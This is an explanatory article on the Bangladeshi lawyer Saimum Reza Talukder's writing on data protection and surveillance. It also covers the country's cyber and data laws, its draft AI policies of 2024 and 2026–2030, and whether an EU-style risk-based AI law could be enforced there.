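# Saimum Reza Talukder and the regulation of artificial intelligence in Bangladesh

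## Who is Saimum Reza Talukder, and what has he written about?

Md Saimum Reza Talukder is a Bangladeshi lawyer who has taught at BRAC University, a private university in Dhaka, and who writes about data protection, surveillance and rights on the internet. His articles go back to 2017, when Bangladesh had no law on personal data. The government has since published a draft national policy on artificial intelligence in 2024 and a replacement draft in January 2026, and lawyers are still debating what an AI law should contain. Talukder's known work is mostly about data and surveillance rather than AI law, so its relevance to that debate is largely indirect.

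### Career and affiliations

BRAC University's profile of Talukder lists two law degrees from the University of Chittagong, a specialised master's in law and digital technologies from Leiden University in the Netherlands, and diplomas from Lund University in Sweden and the Kathmandu School of Law. He belongs to the Dhaka District Bar Association and was already an advocate in Dhaka when he went to Leiden. According to the profile, his research interests are the legal side of big data, AI, data privacy, online expression and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike).

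It also lists him as a member of two working groups. The Bangladesh Internet Freedom Working Group is a project of local and international NGOs that promotes free expression online and tries to influence government policy. The other is the AI Working Group of the Hannah Arendt Center, part of Bard College in New York State, which is supported by the Open Society University Network, an alliance of universities. GHEA21's *Md Saimum Talukder*, a shorter profile on another university network's site, lists both memberships too.

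Of Talukder's affiliations, the AI group is the closest to AI regulation, though it is more a humanities project than a legal one. The Hannah Arendt Center's *AI Working Group* traces it to a 2010 conference on how smart machines affect human freedom and politics. The group later planned a summit in Vienna with sessions on American and European approaches to AI regulation, on deepfakes, and on content moderation as a form of electoral interference. The center's page names no members and includes no essay by Talukder, so his membership is evidence of an interest in the subject but not of which approach to regulation he prefers.

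Two undated profiles call him a senior lecturer at BRAC. The latest dated record of him in that job is *Social Media Regulation and the Rule of Law* (2024), an account of a report launch in Colombo by the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia, which lists him as a senior lecturer among the panellists. According to The New Nation's *ICT prosecutor Reza resigns*, a Saimum Reza Talukder became a prosecutor at the International Crimes Tribunal, the Bangladeshi court that tries crimes against humanity, on 8 October 2024. He resigned in March 2026, saying that he would return to "my previous profession". The name and profession match, but that doesn't prove that the prosecutor and the lecturer are the same man.

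### The two articles of 2017

Talukder's first piece for The Daily Star, an English-language newspaper in Dhaka, was *Big data, algorithm and our next election*, published on 30 July 2017. It is about Cambridge Analytica, an offshoot of the British firm SCL Group. The company gathered personal data, used software to predict how people would behave, and used those predictions in its work for political clients. The piece appeared eight months before the scandal that made the company notorious. Talukder repeated the common belief that its software had helped the Brexit campaign and hurt Hillary Clinton. He then asked what would happen if someone tried the same in Bangladesh, where he expected a general election in 2019.

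He had in mind a party that collects data from social media, buys more from private companies or hacks government servers, and uses what it learns to target voters with propaganda. He was also thinking of a party that uses law enforcement agencies' surveillance technology for its own campaign. This second concern applies mainly to the party in power, since an opposition party does not control the police.

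Talukder then reviewed the existing law. Articles 39 and 43 of the constitution protect free expression and the privacy of home and correspondence, and a few statutes, including the anti-terrorism and money-laundering acts, had some relevant provisions. He thought this was not enough because the rules of an ordinary data protection law were missing. In his view, anyone who collects data should have to state a specific purpose, collect only a proportionate amount, inform people and get their consent beforehand, and delete the data after a certain period. He also wanted the law to limit what the police and private companies may collect, and to provide for a data protection supervisor. He named two European texts as models, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU had passed but which did not apply until May 2018, and the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, a companion law on electronic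 communications that the EU never adopted.

The article is weakest on Cambridge Analytica. Talukder wrote that such a company could predict people's behaviour "with near accuracy" but gave no evidence. His proposal does not depend on this claim, because a party that copies the national identity database has wronged the people in it whether or not its advertisements change any votes.

Twelve days later, in *Reclaiming our privacy in the age of Big Data*, he extended the complaint beyond elections, warning about governments, police and intelligence agencies as well as companies, hackers and terrorist organisations. He wrote that much of the data was collected for money. Citing unnamed studies, Talukder put the value of one person's data at between $1,000 and $3,000 and the industry's 2012 revenue at $156 billion. But he thought it was worse for the state to hold data than for a business to,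 because the state collects it under legal powers and a citizen often has no effective way to challenge the order.

Talukder wrote that the collectors use AI to build profiles of people from presumptions about their personality, movements, social life and past records, and that its algorithms perpetuate racism and discrimination. As examples, he cited criticisms of Google's AI for antisemitism and for showing different prices to people in different places. He covered these in one sentence and did not say which products or tests they came from.

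He again proposed a specialised data protection law as the remedy. He also wanted the constitution's definition of privacy expanded to include data protection, and laws written in "tech-neutral" terms so that new devices would not make them outdated. He did not call for separate duties on the people who build or use AI systems. This suggests that in 2017 he saw discriminatory profiling as a data problem that better control over the data would solve.

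Rules about collection would not stop a bank from collecting loan records lawfully, with consent and for a stated purpose, and then using them to train a scoring system that turns down applicants from poor districts. The GDPR, which he took as his model in July, has an article on decisions made solely by automated means, so a Bangladeshi law that followed it closely would have covered part of the problem.

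His justifications for the law are also in tension. In the same passage, he called personal data "our property" and treated its protection as a precondition of the fundamental right to privacy. On the property view, people may sell their data, so someone who trades contacts and location for a free app has made a bargain. If data protection is part of a fundamental right, the state can forbid some of those bargains even when the customer agrees to them. The consent and purpose rules of the first article fit the second view better, as does his demand that states respect the right even where they hold legal orders for mass surveillance.

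### Later articles and the South Asian study

The Daily Star's author page for Md Saimum Reza Talukder lists nine articles, none of which mentions AI in its title. In November 2017, about ten weeks into the flight of the Rohingya from Myanmar, he wrote about how "humanitarian technology" could help in the crisis. "Uncertainties Abound", from February 2018, opened by crediting the government with bringing internet access to the sub-districts. The list has nothing more until January 2021, when he wrote about whether Rohingya refugees would miss out on Covid-19 vaccines. He published two articles that May, one on official secrecy as a colonial inheritance and one on forcing journalists to reveal the data on their devices. The last two, from September 2021 and February 2024, deal with a planned data protection act and with communication surveillance.

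His largest project was a joint study by the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, LIRNEasia and BRAC's School of Law. The BRAC profile names him as lead researcher and gives the title as "Cybersecurity, Social Media and Information Regulation". The study covered Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, funded it. No report seems to have come out under that title. But in November 2023 the same institutions, with the same funder, released a report on the same three countries, the Centre for Communication Governance's *Social Media Regulation and the Rule of Law* (2023), which is very probably the same study renamed. The book edition, *Social media regulation and the rule of law* (2024), credits the three institutions as authors, so its findings cannot safely be quoted as Talukder's personal opinions.

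The report covers three kinds of rules: those that decide when a platform is liable for what its users post, those that affect how platforms operate and who can access them, and those that make some speech by users an offence. It then uses case studies to compare how officials apply these rules with rule-of-law principles such as the separation of powers and fair procedure.

In its summary of the findings, LIRNEasia criticises all three governments. The executive orders websites blocked, shuts down the internet and demands users' data without effective oversight from courts or parliament, often citing state security. Vaguely worded offences have curtailed lawful speech. Bangladesh and India protect platforms from liability for users' posts on certain conditions, but recent legislation has been weakening that protection.

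The report therefore calls for precise definitions of online harm, narrow national security exceptions, a judge's approval before the state acts, court review afterwards, independent oversight, public disclosure, and a usable complaints process. It also calls for platforms to do more to prevent harm. None of these recommendations is about AI, and the report does not extend them to it, but one can infer that many would apply. For example, police use of face recognition on street cameras raises the same questions of who approved the search and who can examine it later. LIRNEasia's account of the launch in Colombo does not clarify Talukder's own position, because it reports remarks by five other panellists and none by him.

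### Bangladesh's cyber laws and its changes of government

Discussions of digital rules in Bangladesh involve policies, acts and ordinances, which differ in legal force. A policy states what the government intends and does not bind citizens. An act is a law passed by parliament. An ordinance is also law, but the president issues it while parliament is dissolved or not sitting. Under Article 93 of the constitution, the government must lay an ordinance before parliament at its next meeting, and the ordinance lapses thirty days later unless parliament enacts it.

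Ahmed (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reform in Bangladesh* that policies shape what legislators intend, how officials act and how judges read the law. But nobody can sue a ministry for breaking a policy, and both of the government's AI texts are draft policies.

The binding law on online conduct starts with the Information and Communication Technology Act of 2006. Its section 57 made it a crime to publish "offensive" material online but didn't clearly define the term, and at least 1,271 people reportedly faced charges under it before its repeal in 2018. The Digital Security Act 2018 was supposed to address the complaints about section 57. Ahmed reads it as mostly spreading that section over four new ones, one of which, section 28, again failed to define its offence precisely. Other provisions gave sweeping powers of arrest over online speech.

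This is why people feared the act. The Daily Star's *From censorship to chaos, we must steer clear of the extremes* describes arrests, long detentions and prosecutions of journalists, students and ordinary citizens over social media posts. Ahmed puts the number of cases filed between September 2018 and January 2023 at more than 7,000, though this doesn't show how many ended in conviction. The prospect of arrest was probably enough to deter people from posting criticism of a minister.

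Parliament replaced the act with the Cyber Security Act 2023, which softened penalties and tightened some definitions. Critics still objected that the authorities could misuse it. Less than two years later, on 21 May 2025, the Cyber Protection Ordinance repealed it. The ordinance is the first of these laws to mention AI, referring to "AI software agents" and large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Ahmed complains that it leaves the terms undefined or underdeveloped and does not settle who is liable when an AI system does harm.

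The 2025 law is an ordinance because the interim government that issued it had no parliament to pass acts. In August 2024 a student-led uprising brought down the Awami League government of Sheikh Hasina, prime minister since 2009. The president dissolved parliament, and the interim government, led by the economist Muhammad Yunus, took over. It also published the second draft AI policy in January 2026, a few weeks before it left office.

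The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won the election that followed, and by 17 February 2026 The Daily Star had run a headline about the challenges ahead for the government of the party's leader, Tarique Rahman. The new government inherited an AI policy still in draft, and the new parliament had to decide which of the interim government's ordinances to keep. Everything Talukder is known to have published on data and surveillance predates these changes, and he addressed it to a previous government.

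## What does he argue about data protection and surveillance, and should those laws come before an AI law?

Talukder's main complaint in his 2021 and 2024 articles is that Bangladeshi officials can get people's data without asking a judge. He supported a data protection law but feared that the government would exempt its own agencies from it. Parliament passed a data protection law in April 2026, so readers can now compare it with what he asked for.

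### Searches of journalists' devices

In *Self-incrimination through forced revelations of journalistic data*, published in The Daily Star in May 2021, Talukder wrote about officials demanding access to a journalist's phone. The phone may hold evidence of the offence under investigation, but it also holds private messages and the names of sources for unrelated stories. He wrote that no Bangladeshi law recognised this difference between a digital crime scene and a physical one.

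Talukder objected to powers in three statutes. Section 43 of the Digital Security Act let police seize a computer or phone and take data from it if they believed someone might destroy the evidence. Under the Telecommunication Act 2001, an inspector from the telecoms regulator could examine data that an official had obtained by misusing telecoms equipment and passed to a journalist. Section 8 of the Official Secrets Act 1923 (he dates it 1932) obliges everyone to give information about a suspected offence on demand. He thought these powers conflicted with Article 35(4) of the constitution, which bars the state from making an accused person a witness against himself, and with Article 43, which protects the privacy of correspondence. He asked whether the provisions should be declared unconstitutional, and called for a higher threshold before officials can see the data of journalists and human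 rights defenders.

His best example is the Ukrainian journalist Natalia Sedletska. A Ukrainian court had given prosecutors access to 17 months of her phone data, and in April 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour because no overriding public interest justified the search. A judge had approved that search, so a warrant requirement alone would not have protected her, and the law also has to specify when a judge must refuse.

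The constitutional argument has gaps. Article 35(4) protects a person "accused of any offence", which may not help a journalist the police question as a witness. Article 43 allows reasonable restrictions for state security and public order, and the government would say these statutes qualify. Talukder also compared section 43 to the film *Minority Report*, because the section let police arrest someone who was about to commit a crime. But a power to arrest does not change what counts as a crime, and a court would still need proof of an act to convict anyone.

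### Surveillance without a judge

In *Communication surveillance vs right to privacy*, which The Daily Star published in February 2024, Talukder extended the complaint from journalists to everyone. He accepted that the state must sometimes intercept messages, for example to investigate crimes or terrorism, as long as it targets specific users and follows a legal procedure. He objected, section by section, to powers that officials can use on their own authority.

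| Provision | Who may act | What they may do, according to Talukder |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunication Act 2001, section 61 | An inspector | Inspect telecoms equipment and copy data from it |
| ICT Act 2006, section 46 | Law enforcement agencies, with permission from an official called the controller | Make a user decrypt information |
| ICT Act 2006, section 80 | The controller, an authorised official, or a police officer from sub-inspector up | Seize a device on suspicion of an offence under the act |
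| Cyber Security Act 2023, section 42 | A police officer from inspector up | Seize computers and data, even before a suspected offence |
| Cyber Security Act 2023, section 45 | The investigating officer | Request information from people and service providers |
| Draft data protection act 2023, section 40 | The planned data protection board | Request any personal data that an organisation holds |

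Sections 33 and 34 of the 2023 draft would also have allowed exemptions from the data protection principles for any person or organisation, including the police. Talukder warned that the state could use these exemptions to support mass surveillance. He wanted Bangladesh to adopt the "Necessity and Proportionality Principles", which civil society groups drew up in 2014, and to expand Article 43 of the constitution. A person interviewed by Dhaka Law Review also finds Article 43 narrow, because it deals with physical intrusion and secret communication but does not give people control over their data.

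Most of the powers in the table are for seizing devices or demanding records during an investigation, which is narrower than mass surveillance. Talukder left out stronger evidence, a 2006 amendment to the telecoms law that lets the government authorise any security officer to record what any customer sends, on grounds of national security or public order. Global Voices had described the amendment in 2021, citing Human Rights Watch.

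His remedy is also indirect, because a broader Article 43 would give people a better basis for challenging a search in court only after it had happened. Parliament could protect them sooner, without amending the constitution, by writing a warrant requirement into each of these sections.

### The draft data protection act

Transparency International Bangladesh's *TIB Review on Proposed Personal Data Protection Ordinance 2025* traces the plans for a data law to 2018, when the Digital Security Act made it an offence to collect or use someone's identity information without permission. By November 2020 officials had a draft modelled on the GDPR. A September 2021 news report in The Daily Star, *Personal Data Protection Law*, quotes Talukder's objections to it.

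The draft exempted data processing that was "necessary for functions of the government", and agencies building a case against someone did not have to comply. The government could also exempt whole classes of data controllers (the people or bodies in charge of processing data) by publishing a notice. Talukder said these loopholes "will nullify the whole purpose of the law". He also objected that the director general of the Digital Security Agency, who was to enforce the law, would be immune from prosecution for anything done in good faith. He thought this contradicted the constitution's guarantee of equality before the law.

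Tarique Barkatullah, who helped write the draft, answered that his team had looked at more than 130 laws from around the world and all had similar provisions for law enforcement. That doesn't settle the matter, because exemptions vary in breadth. The EU, for instance, has a separate directive that puts data protection duties on the police. Talukder's point about immunity is weaker, since many statutes protect officials who act in good faith, and a citizen can still ask the High Court to overturn what they did.

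At an online discussion reported in The Daily Star's *Choosing control over protection*, he added that the draft did not clearly define which agencies could see which kinds of data. In his September 2021 Daily Star article, *With a new data protection act on the cards*, he wrote, for example, that census data should not go to every government institution and that police should not see sensitive court files without the court's permission. He also recalled that mobile operators' agents had collected fingerprints to register SIM cards, and asked whether third parties should be allowed to do this just because the government wanted it.

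Talukder's clearest statement on AI is in the same article, where he wrote that governments were using AI on large datasets to identify risks and decide priorities. He said such use must be regulated and transparent, must not discriminate when it picks people out, and must come with accountability if something goes wrong. He then asked whether the planned act would restrict automated processing. He treated AI as a matter for data protection law and did not mention a separate AI law.

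### The dispute over data localisation

Data localisation is a legal duty to keep personal data, or a copy of it, on servers inside the country. Under the draft, every data controller had to keep at least one "serving copy" in Bangladesh and could not send personal data abroad without the government's permission.

Talukder's first objection to localisation was political. He saw it as a way for a state to control the internet through its physical structure, and pointed to Russia, where a court had recently fined Google for refusing to store users' data locally. He also thought it could make data less secure, because Bangladesh had only a few data centres and hackers would know where to look, whereas the big technology companies spread their data over many servers. Global Voices reported this argument along with his warning that journalists' sources and human rights defenders would be particularly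 at risk. In his own article the danger to sources comes from exempting the police, but the two problems are connected, since police in Dhaka can seize a server there much more easily than one in Singapore.

Ministers presented localisation as a matter of national control. Zunaid Ahmed Palak, then state minister for ICT, said the law was meant to keep Bangladeshis' data in the country, and that foreign organisations that did not comply would "not be allowed to operate". Mustafa Jabbar, the telecoms minister, said its purposes were data protection, privacy and control of social media. A better argument for localisation is that if a foreign company leaks Bangladeshis' data, a regulator in Dhaka cannot inspect its servers and has to rely on the company or another government to cooperate. But Barkatullah doubted that Bangladesh had the leverage to make foreign companies comply, and said the government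 did not want to put off investors.

Localisation would be a much greater security risk if the rule banned foreign storage. If companies may keep other copies abroad, a local copy gives hackers one more target but does not concentrate the data in one place. Talukder also cited the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh Bank as a reason to keep data centres' details secret, but that is a poor example because the thieves used the bank's credentials to send false payment orders. He did accept that localisation might be useful for critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that essential services depend on.

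### What became law

Bangladesh Government Press's *Extraordinary Gazette of November 2025* (2025) lists the Personal Data Protection Ordinance under 6 November. The president amended the ordinance in February 2026, and parliament replaced it with the Personal Data Protection Act 2026 in April.

The consent rules are close to what Talukder had wanted since 2017. Wali and Amjad (2026), in *An Overview of Bangladesh's Personal Data Protection Act, 2026*, explain that consent must be specific, freely given and revocable. Whoever asks for it must state the purpose, how long they will keep the data and who else will receive it. The act treats people's rights over their data as inalienable, so a company cannot make customers sign them away.

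But an organisation may process data without consent to carry out a contract or a duty under any existing law, or if the person has voluntarily made the data public. The exception for legal duties leaves Talukder's 2024 complaint largely unaddressed, because a phone company can still hand over records when another statute requires it. The exception for public data could help the political party he imagined in 2017, which collected voters' social media posts.

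The government moved towards his position on localisation. According to Mahbub and Jamil, lawyers who summarised the 2025 ordinance, it divided data into public, internal, confidential and restricted classes, and organisations had to store the last two in Bangladesh. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President implemented Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Ordinance, 2026*, the February amendment required only a synchronised local copy of cloud data, if the data was restricted or was processed by critical information infrastructure. This is close to the exception Talukder allowed in 2021. Wali and Amjad add that the 2026 act limits large transfers abroad of identity numbers, biometric data and criminal records.

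He got much less on state exemptions. Dhaka Law Review calls section 24 of the ordinance a "broad exemption clause" covering national security, defence, public order and public interest. When the interim government approved the draft, Prothom Alo's *Personal data protection ordinance* also warned that the draft kept broad executive powers open to misuse. The act probably retains section 24, since it seems to follow the ordinance's numbering. For instance, section 23 deals with chief data officers in both. "Public interest" is the most worrying of the four grounds because officials could apply it to almost anything.

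The regulator is the National Data Management Authority, which some English texts call the National Data Governance Authority. It can inspect premises, give binding instructions and impose fines. It also makes data policy and coordinates data officers across the ministries, and it needs the government's approval for its operating procedures. The authority looks more like a government department than the independent commission the journalist Kamal Ahmed called for at the online discussion. It would therefore supervise ministries that it works with every day, although it is still a better choice than the Digital Security Agency.

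Fines go up to 2.5 million taka (about $20,000), a small expense for a large bank, or 5 million for organisations that the government designates as significant, with more for repeat violations. CCIA (2026), an American technology industry association, quotes a provision that also lets the authority fine directors and employees who were involved. DigiBangla Tech's *Bangladesh Enforces Personal Data Protection Ordinance with Local Storage Mandate* (2026) reported that the February amendment removed prison sentences from section 48 and left only fines. Talukder might have approved of that change, since he wrote in 2021 that punishment should not be the main concern of a data law.

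Greenleaf and Al Razi note in *Bangladesh's unconventional data privacy Ordinance* that the ordinance first took effect without its enforcement rules, the sections on complaints and offences.

IANS's *Bangladesh's data protection law lacks power to protect citizen data* (2026) describes hundreds of Facebook posts and advertisements offering the voter list for as little as 30 taka, about 25 cents. The list included names, birth dates, occupations and home addresses. In 2017, Talukder had feared that a party might hack government servers for personal data, but anyone could buy this list.

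### Should data protection come first?

Talukder is not known to have written or said whether a data protection law should come before an AI law. Bangladesh now has a data protection act but no AI law, so the remaining question is whether to delay an AI law until the data act is working.

The case for delaying an AI law is mostly practical. Software that scores borrowers or recognises faces runs on personal data, and a regulator can't judge it properly without knowing where the data came from. The data act requires organisations to keep records of their processing for at least five years and lets the data authority inspect them. Without a working data authority, an AI law would have to set up much of this itself. The EU followed the same order, adopting the GDPR in 2016 and its AI Act in 2024.

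One can infer another reason from Talukder's work. If the police can take data without a judge's approval, and the data law exempts them, an AI law with the same exemption would not restrain their use of face recognition either. It would make sense to narrow the exemption first, but this could take a long time. Bangladesh took more than seven years to go from the Digital Security Act to a data protection act, and the exemption remained in every known draft.

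Data protection does not cover some harms well. If a deepfake, a realistic video made with AI, shows a real candidate taking a bribe, the data act may apply because the candidate is identifiable. But the procedure starts with a written application to whoever controls the data, which is of little use against an anonymous account two days before an election. If the video instead shows an invented witness describing a riot that never happened, it may not violate any real person's data rights. A ministry could also use AI to divide flood relief among sub-districts from satellite images alone. If the system consistently underestimated the damage in one area, people there would get too little relief, even though no one had processed their personal data.

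There is a good argument for delaying a comprehensive AI law that relies on the data authority, but only a weak one for delaying a short rule against election deepfakes, which parliament could pass now.

### A loan refused by an algorithm

The Daily Star's *Data Frontiers* (2026) mentions credit among the decisions that data now shapes. Suppose a shopkeeper in Kurigram, a poor northern district, applies for a loan, and the bank's software rejects her application after scoring her repayment history, phone use and address.

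Under the 2026 act, the bank has to tell her what kinds of data it collects and why. She can apply in writing to see her data and find out who else has received it. If the bank has recorded a payment as missed when she made it, she can ask for a correction. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing, and she can have the entry marked as disputed and the authority notified. She can also take her data to another lender.

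According to a state news agency report cited by The Daily Star (2026), the act also lets people restrict automated decisions made with their data, and Wali and Amjad describe a right to withdraw consent to such decisions. But withdrawal does not undo processing that was lawful at the time, so the bank's refusal would probably stand. If she withdraws consent before applying, the bank might not consider her at all, because nothing in Wali and Amjad's summary requires it to have a person assess her application instead.

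If all her data is correct and the software marked her down because borrowers in Kurigram have often defaulted, she has nothing to correct. Wali and Amjad list no right to an explanation of the score or to a new decision by a person. The authority could fine the bank for violating her data rights, but it is unclear whether an unfair score violates any of them. Talukder's 2021 conditions, that automated processing must not discriminate and that someone must be accountable, would cover her case better than the act does.

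Other laws could give her some of what she lacks. American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whether or not they used AI, and Bangladesh's central bank could consider a similar rule. The GDPR gives people a right to human review of certain automated decisions, and parliament could add a similar right to the data act. An AI law would be most useful for what happens before she applies. It could require the bank to test whether the software wrongly rejects more people from some districts than from others, and to publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of the harm the system could do. It could also put duties on the company that built the software, which may never have handled her data.

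## Would a risk-based AI law on the European model suit Bangladesh?

The draft AI policy of January 2026 would give the shopkeeper in Kurigram some protection that the data act does not. It treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, so her bank would have to assess the possible harm and keep a person in charge of the system. The approach comes from the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. Few critics of the draft dispute this approach, but most doubt that the Bangladeshi state could enforce it.

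Talukder is not known to have commented on the EU AI Act, the capacity of regulators or either draft policy, so the arguments in this section come from other people.

### The 2024 draft and the promised AI act

The ICT Division published the Draft National AI Policy 2024 early that year, under the Awami League government. The Business Standard's *Draft by Sept to enact law checking AI misuse* (2024) lists the draft's six principles: equality and fairness, transparency and accountability, safety and robustness, sustainability, partnership, and "human-centered AI". The draft was mainly a plan for adopting AI in areas including the courts, telecoms, farming and transport.

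Under the draft AI policy, a new National Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence would have coordinated projects, measured their social and economic effects, and kept any regulation "proportional to the risk", according to The Daily Star's *Govt drafts AI policy to tap its potential, tackle concerns*. The draft therefore already included the idea of risk-based regulation, but press accounts of it mention no tiers and no banned uses. It left the legal details to a separate national strategy, which officials would update every two years. In The Daily Star's *National AI Policy must address vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*, the graduate researcher Amio Galib Chowdhury complained that the draft opposed bias without giving any guidance on representative training data. For example, diagnostic software trained mostly on data from patients in rich countries may work badly on Bangladeshi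 patients.

The most disputed part of the draft was clause 4.2.6, which raised the prospect of AI-powered surveillance for national security. The Daily Star's *An Overview of Bangladesh National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2024* found no details in the draft about how defence and security bodies would use AI. If both readings are right, the draft allowed for surveillance without limiting it.

The government also wanted a binding law. On 4 April 2024 the law minister, Anisul Huq, said that officials would have a draft AI act ready by September. Zunaid Ahmed Palak, the state minister for ICT, said it would protect people from unethical uses of AI and punish wrongdoers. His example of misuse was a video, which he called a deepfake, that made a newly built ICT park look abandoned. The example was unfortunate because the video targeted a government project, and officials had already used two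 earlier laws against their online critics. The government fell in August, and the plan for the act lapsed.

### Objections from rights groups and from a telecoms lawyer

Transparency International Bangladesh, an anti-corruption group, and Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, issued a joint statement the day before Huq spoke. In Transparency International Bangladesh's *National AI policy formulation* (2024), they objected that the government had shut civil society out of the drafting. The draft policy listed human rights as a basic principle in clause 3.6 but left them out of the sections on priorities, implementation and challenges. Almost every member of the proposed advisory council, including its chair, would represent a government body. The two groups wanted the government to redraft the whole policy and remove the surveillance measures, which they thought could lead to a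 "police state".

Their complaint about consultation looks justified. About 26 stakeholders gave their views at the next day's meeting on the AI act, and The Business Standard describes them as representing industry and academia. The warning about a police state is harder to assess, but the police already had broad powers to take data, and a policy can direct money to software for analysing it.

Shahed Alam, a barrister and telecoms specialist, had the opposite worry. In The Daily Star's *We need to act on AI now*, he praised the draft policy but objected to the planned act. He argued that a law has to set out what people may and may not do, and that Bangladesh had too little experience of AI to know what those rules should be. He feared that penalties would scare off developers while the government was trying to raise ICT exports to $5 billion, and that start-ups would suffer most because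 they lack the resources of the global platforms. He also pointed out that only the EU had passed an AI act, while Britain, Singapore, Japan and Australia relied on existing laws or voluntary guidance.

That comparison is out of date, because Vietnam has had a risk-based AI law since 1 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including measures regarding prohibited acts enters into force*. The export argument is also weaker than it looks, because the EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. A Dhaka firm that sells recruitment software to a German employer will have to meet the European rules whether or not Bangladesh passes a similar law.

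Alam's point about start-ups is stronger. A five-person company that sells only in Bangladesh would face new paperwork, with no compliance department to do it. Md Ashraful Goni, who teaches at Stony Brook University in New York, made a similar criticism of the 2026 draft, although he liked its emphasis on rights. He told Hasan, in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*, that impact assessments and centralised oversight could burden early-stage innovators, and that strong rules without technical capacity could slow innovation.

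### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk tiers, mainly by what people use them for. It places few duties on software that unlocks a phone by recognizing its owner's face, but it bans most police use of live face recognition on the street.

| Tier | Example | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result | Ban | February 2025 |
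| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Testing, record-keeping, human oversight and other duties | December 2027 |
| Limited risk | A customer-service chatbot | Users must know that they are dealing with a machine | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No special duties | Not applicable |

Most of the obligations apply to the high-risk tier. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must identify its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. For most stand-alone systems, the maker assesses its own compliance, and the authorities can inspect later. This saves a regulator a lot of work at the start, but makers have little reason to be careful unless they think an inspection is likely.

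The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products covered by other EU safety laws. The amendment also banned using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and the law firm Garrigues says these bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

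Because of the delay, no company has yet had to comply with the act's most demanding part, so Bangladeshi legislators can study the text but not yet how well it works. Some of the text may also not be worth copying. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supports risk-based regulation but argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that important provisions of the act do not follow that approach.

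The European act also has a large exemption for AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Vietnam's law has a similar one. The European act lets police use live face recognition to look for suspects in certain serious crimes, but normally only after a judge or an independent authority approves. Judging by his articles on surveillance, Talukder would probably welcome the approval requirement and worry about the exemption.

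### The 2026–2030 draft

Officials gave two conflicting explanations for replacing the 2024 draft with the Draft National AI Policy 2026–2030. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, who ran the ministry for the interim government, told Hasan that the 2024 draft had concentrated on infrastructure and the new one on delivering services. According to an ICT Division press release, reported in DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026), the 2024 draft was about services and the new one lays foundations.

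The difference in regulation is much clearer, because the new draft has four risk tiers like the EU's. It would ban social scoring, "indiscriminate biometric surveillance" and deepfakes meant to disrupt elections. *Bangladesh's AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026) also lists AI-enabled weapons among the bans and describes the surveillance ban as covering real-time biometric surveillance in public places. If the final wording covers only "indiscriminate" surveillance, the police could argue that a camera looking for twenty wanted men is not indiscriminate, even though it scans the face of everyone who walks past.

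The ban on election deepfakes goes further than the EU AI Act, which mostly requires people to label them. The ban addresses a gap in the data act, but an official would have to decide which videos threaten democracy. Naya Diganta's *দেশ বদলাবে নাকি বাড়াবে নতুন ঝুঁকি*, a Bangla newspaper report from July 2026, notes that the draft would stop the government from classing political speech, criticism or journalism as harmful AI content. Critics told the paper that vague clauses on deepfakes and disinformation could still be used against dissenters, which is a reasonable fear after the Digital Security Act.

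High-risk uses, including healthcare, law enforcement, employment, public services and credit, would need an algorithmic impact assessment and human oversight. Wasif also describes rights to have an automated decision explained, to challenge it and to have a person review it, which would cover most of what the shopkeeper needs. The draft adds strict liability, so a bank would be responsible for harm from its scoring software even if it intended none. The EU AI Act has no such rule on compensation.

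A National Data Governance and Innovation Agency would coordinate supervision, and existing ministries would oversee AI in their own sectors. An Independent Oversight Committee would audit systems for bias and recommend that the government suspend those that violate rights. A recommendation may be enough to stop a hospital's software, but a home minister could ignore one about a system the police use.

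The bans and the liability rule would not be legally binding until parliament passed a law. The oversight committee needs a separate act, which nobody had drafted by late January. Hasan reports that the policy would run until 2030 and that a permanent AI act would then replace it.

### Could Bangladesh enforce it?

In November 2025 the UN agencies UNESCO and UNDP and the ICT Division published the *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, which follows a method UNESCO has used in more than 60 countries. Digital Watch's *Bangladesh unveils national roadmap for ethical AI development* says the assessment found solid progress in online government and high public trust in digital services. The problems include patchy internet access, limited computing power, and weak data protection and cybersecurity. Wasif adds that the assessment identified 15 priority actions and found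 government data fragmented, curricula outdated and teaching on AI ethics "nearly absent".

Some of these findings have little bearing on regulation. A shortage of advanced chips makes it harder to build AI in Bangladesh, but an official does not need advanced chips to read a bank's impact assessment. The fragmented data and the lack of ethics teaching are more serious for a regulator, which needs reliable records and people who know what to look for in them.

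Shoumya Chowdhury and Anmita Das are former Bangladeshi civil servants now studying AI at the University of Melbourne. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (2026), they count seven regulatory bodies in the draft, for a country with an income of about $2,800 per person. They expect the planned data authority to start with about a dozen officials from the ICT Division, most of whom would know nothing about machine learning. The EU's AI Office has around 140 staff and works alongside authorities in 27 countries, yet only eight of those countries had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline.

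They also give examples from other countries:

- Rwanda approved an AI policy in April 2023 that would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years. It had raised $1.2 million by the end of the period they cite, 2023, and its Responsible AI Office has not opened.
- Ghana launched a strategy in October 2023, and its cabinet took more than two years to approve it. The office it promised does not exist.
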